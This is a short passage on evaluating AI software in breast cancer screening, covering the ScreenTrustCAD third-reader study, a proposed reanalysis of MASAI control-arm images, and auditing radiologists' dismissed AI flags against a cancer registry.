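Screening programmes have already tried a less demanding approach. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the software acted as a third reader and the two radiologists couldn't see its results. Any examination the software scored above a set level went to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had passed it. Everyone's first opinion was therefore independent, and no single radiologist could dismiss a flag. But the conference could still dismiss one, and the women whose flags it dismissed would also need follow-up to show whether it was right.

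Researchers could also learn from MASAI's control arm, because Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's images for later analysis. Running the same version of the tool on the control images would identify the women it would have flagged. If radiologists recalled these women almost as often as they recalled flagged women in the AI arm, the flags changed few decisions. If they recalled them far less often, later diagnoses in the two groups would help show whether the additional recalls in the AI arm helped or harmed the women.

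Until there is such a trial, a hospital can at least keep a list of the flags each radiologist dismisses, check it against the cancer registry every year, and tell the radiologist what happened to the women on it.
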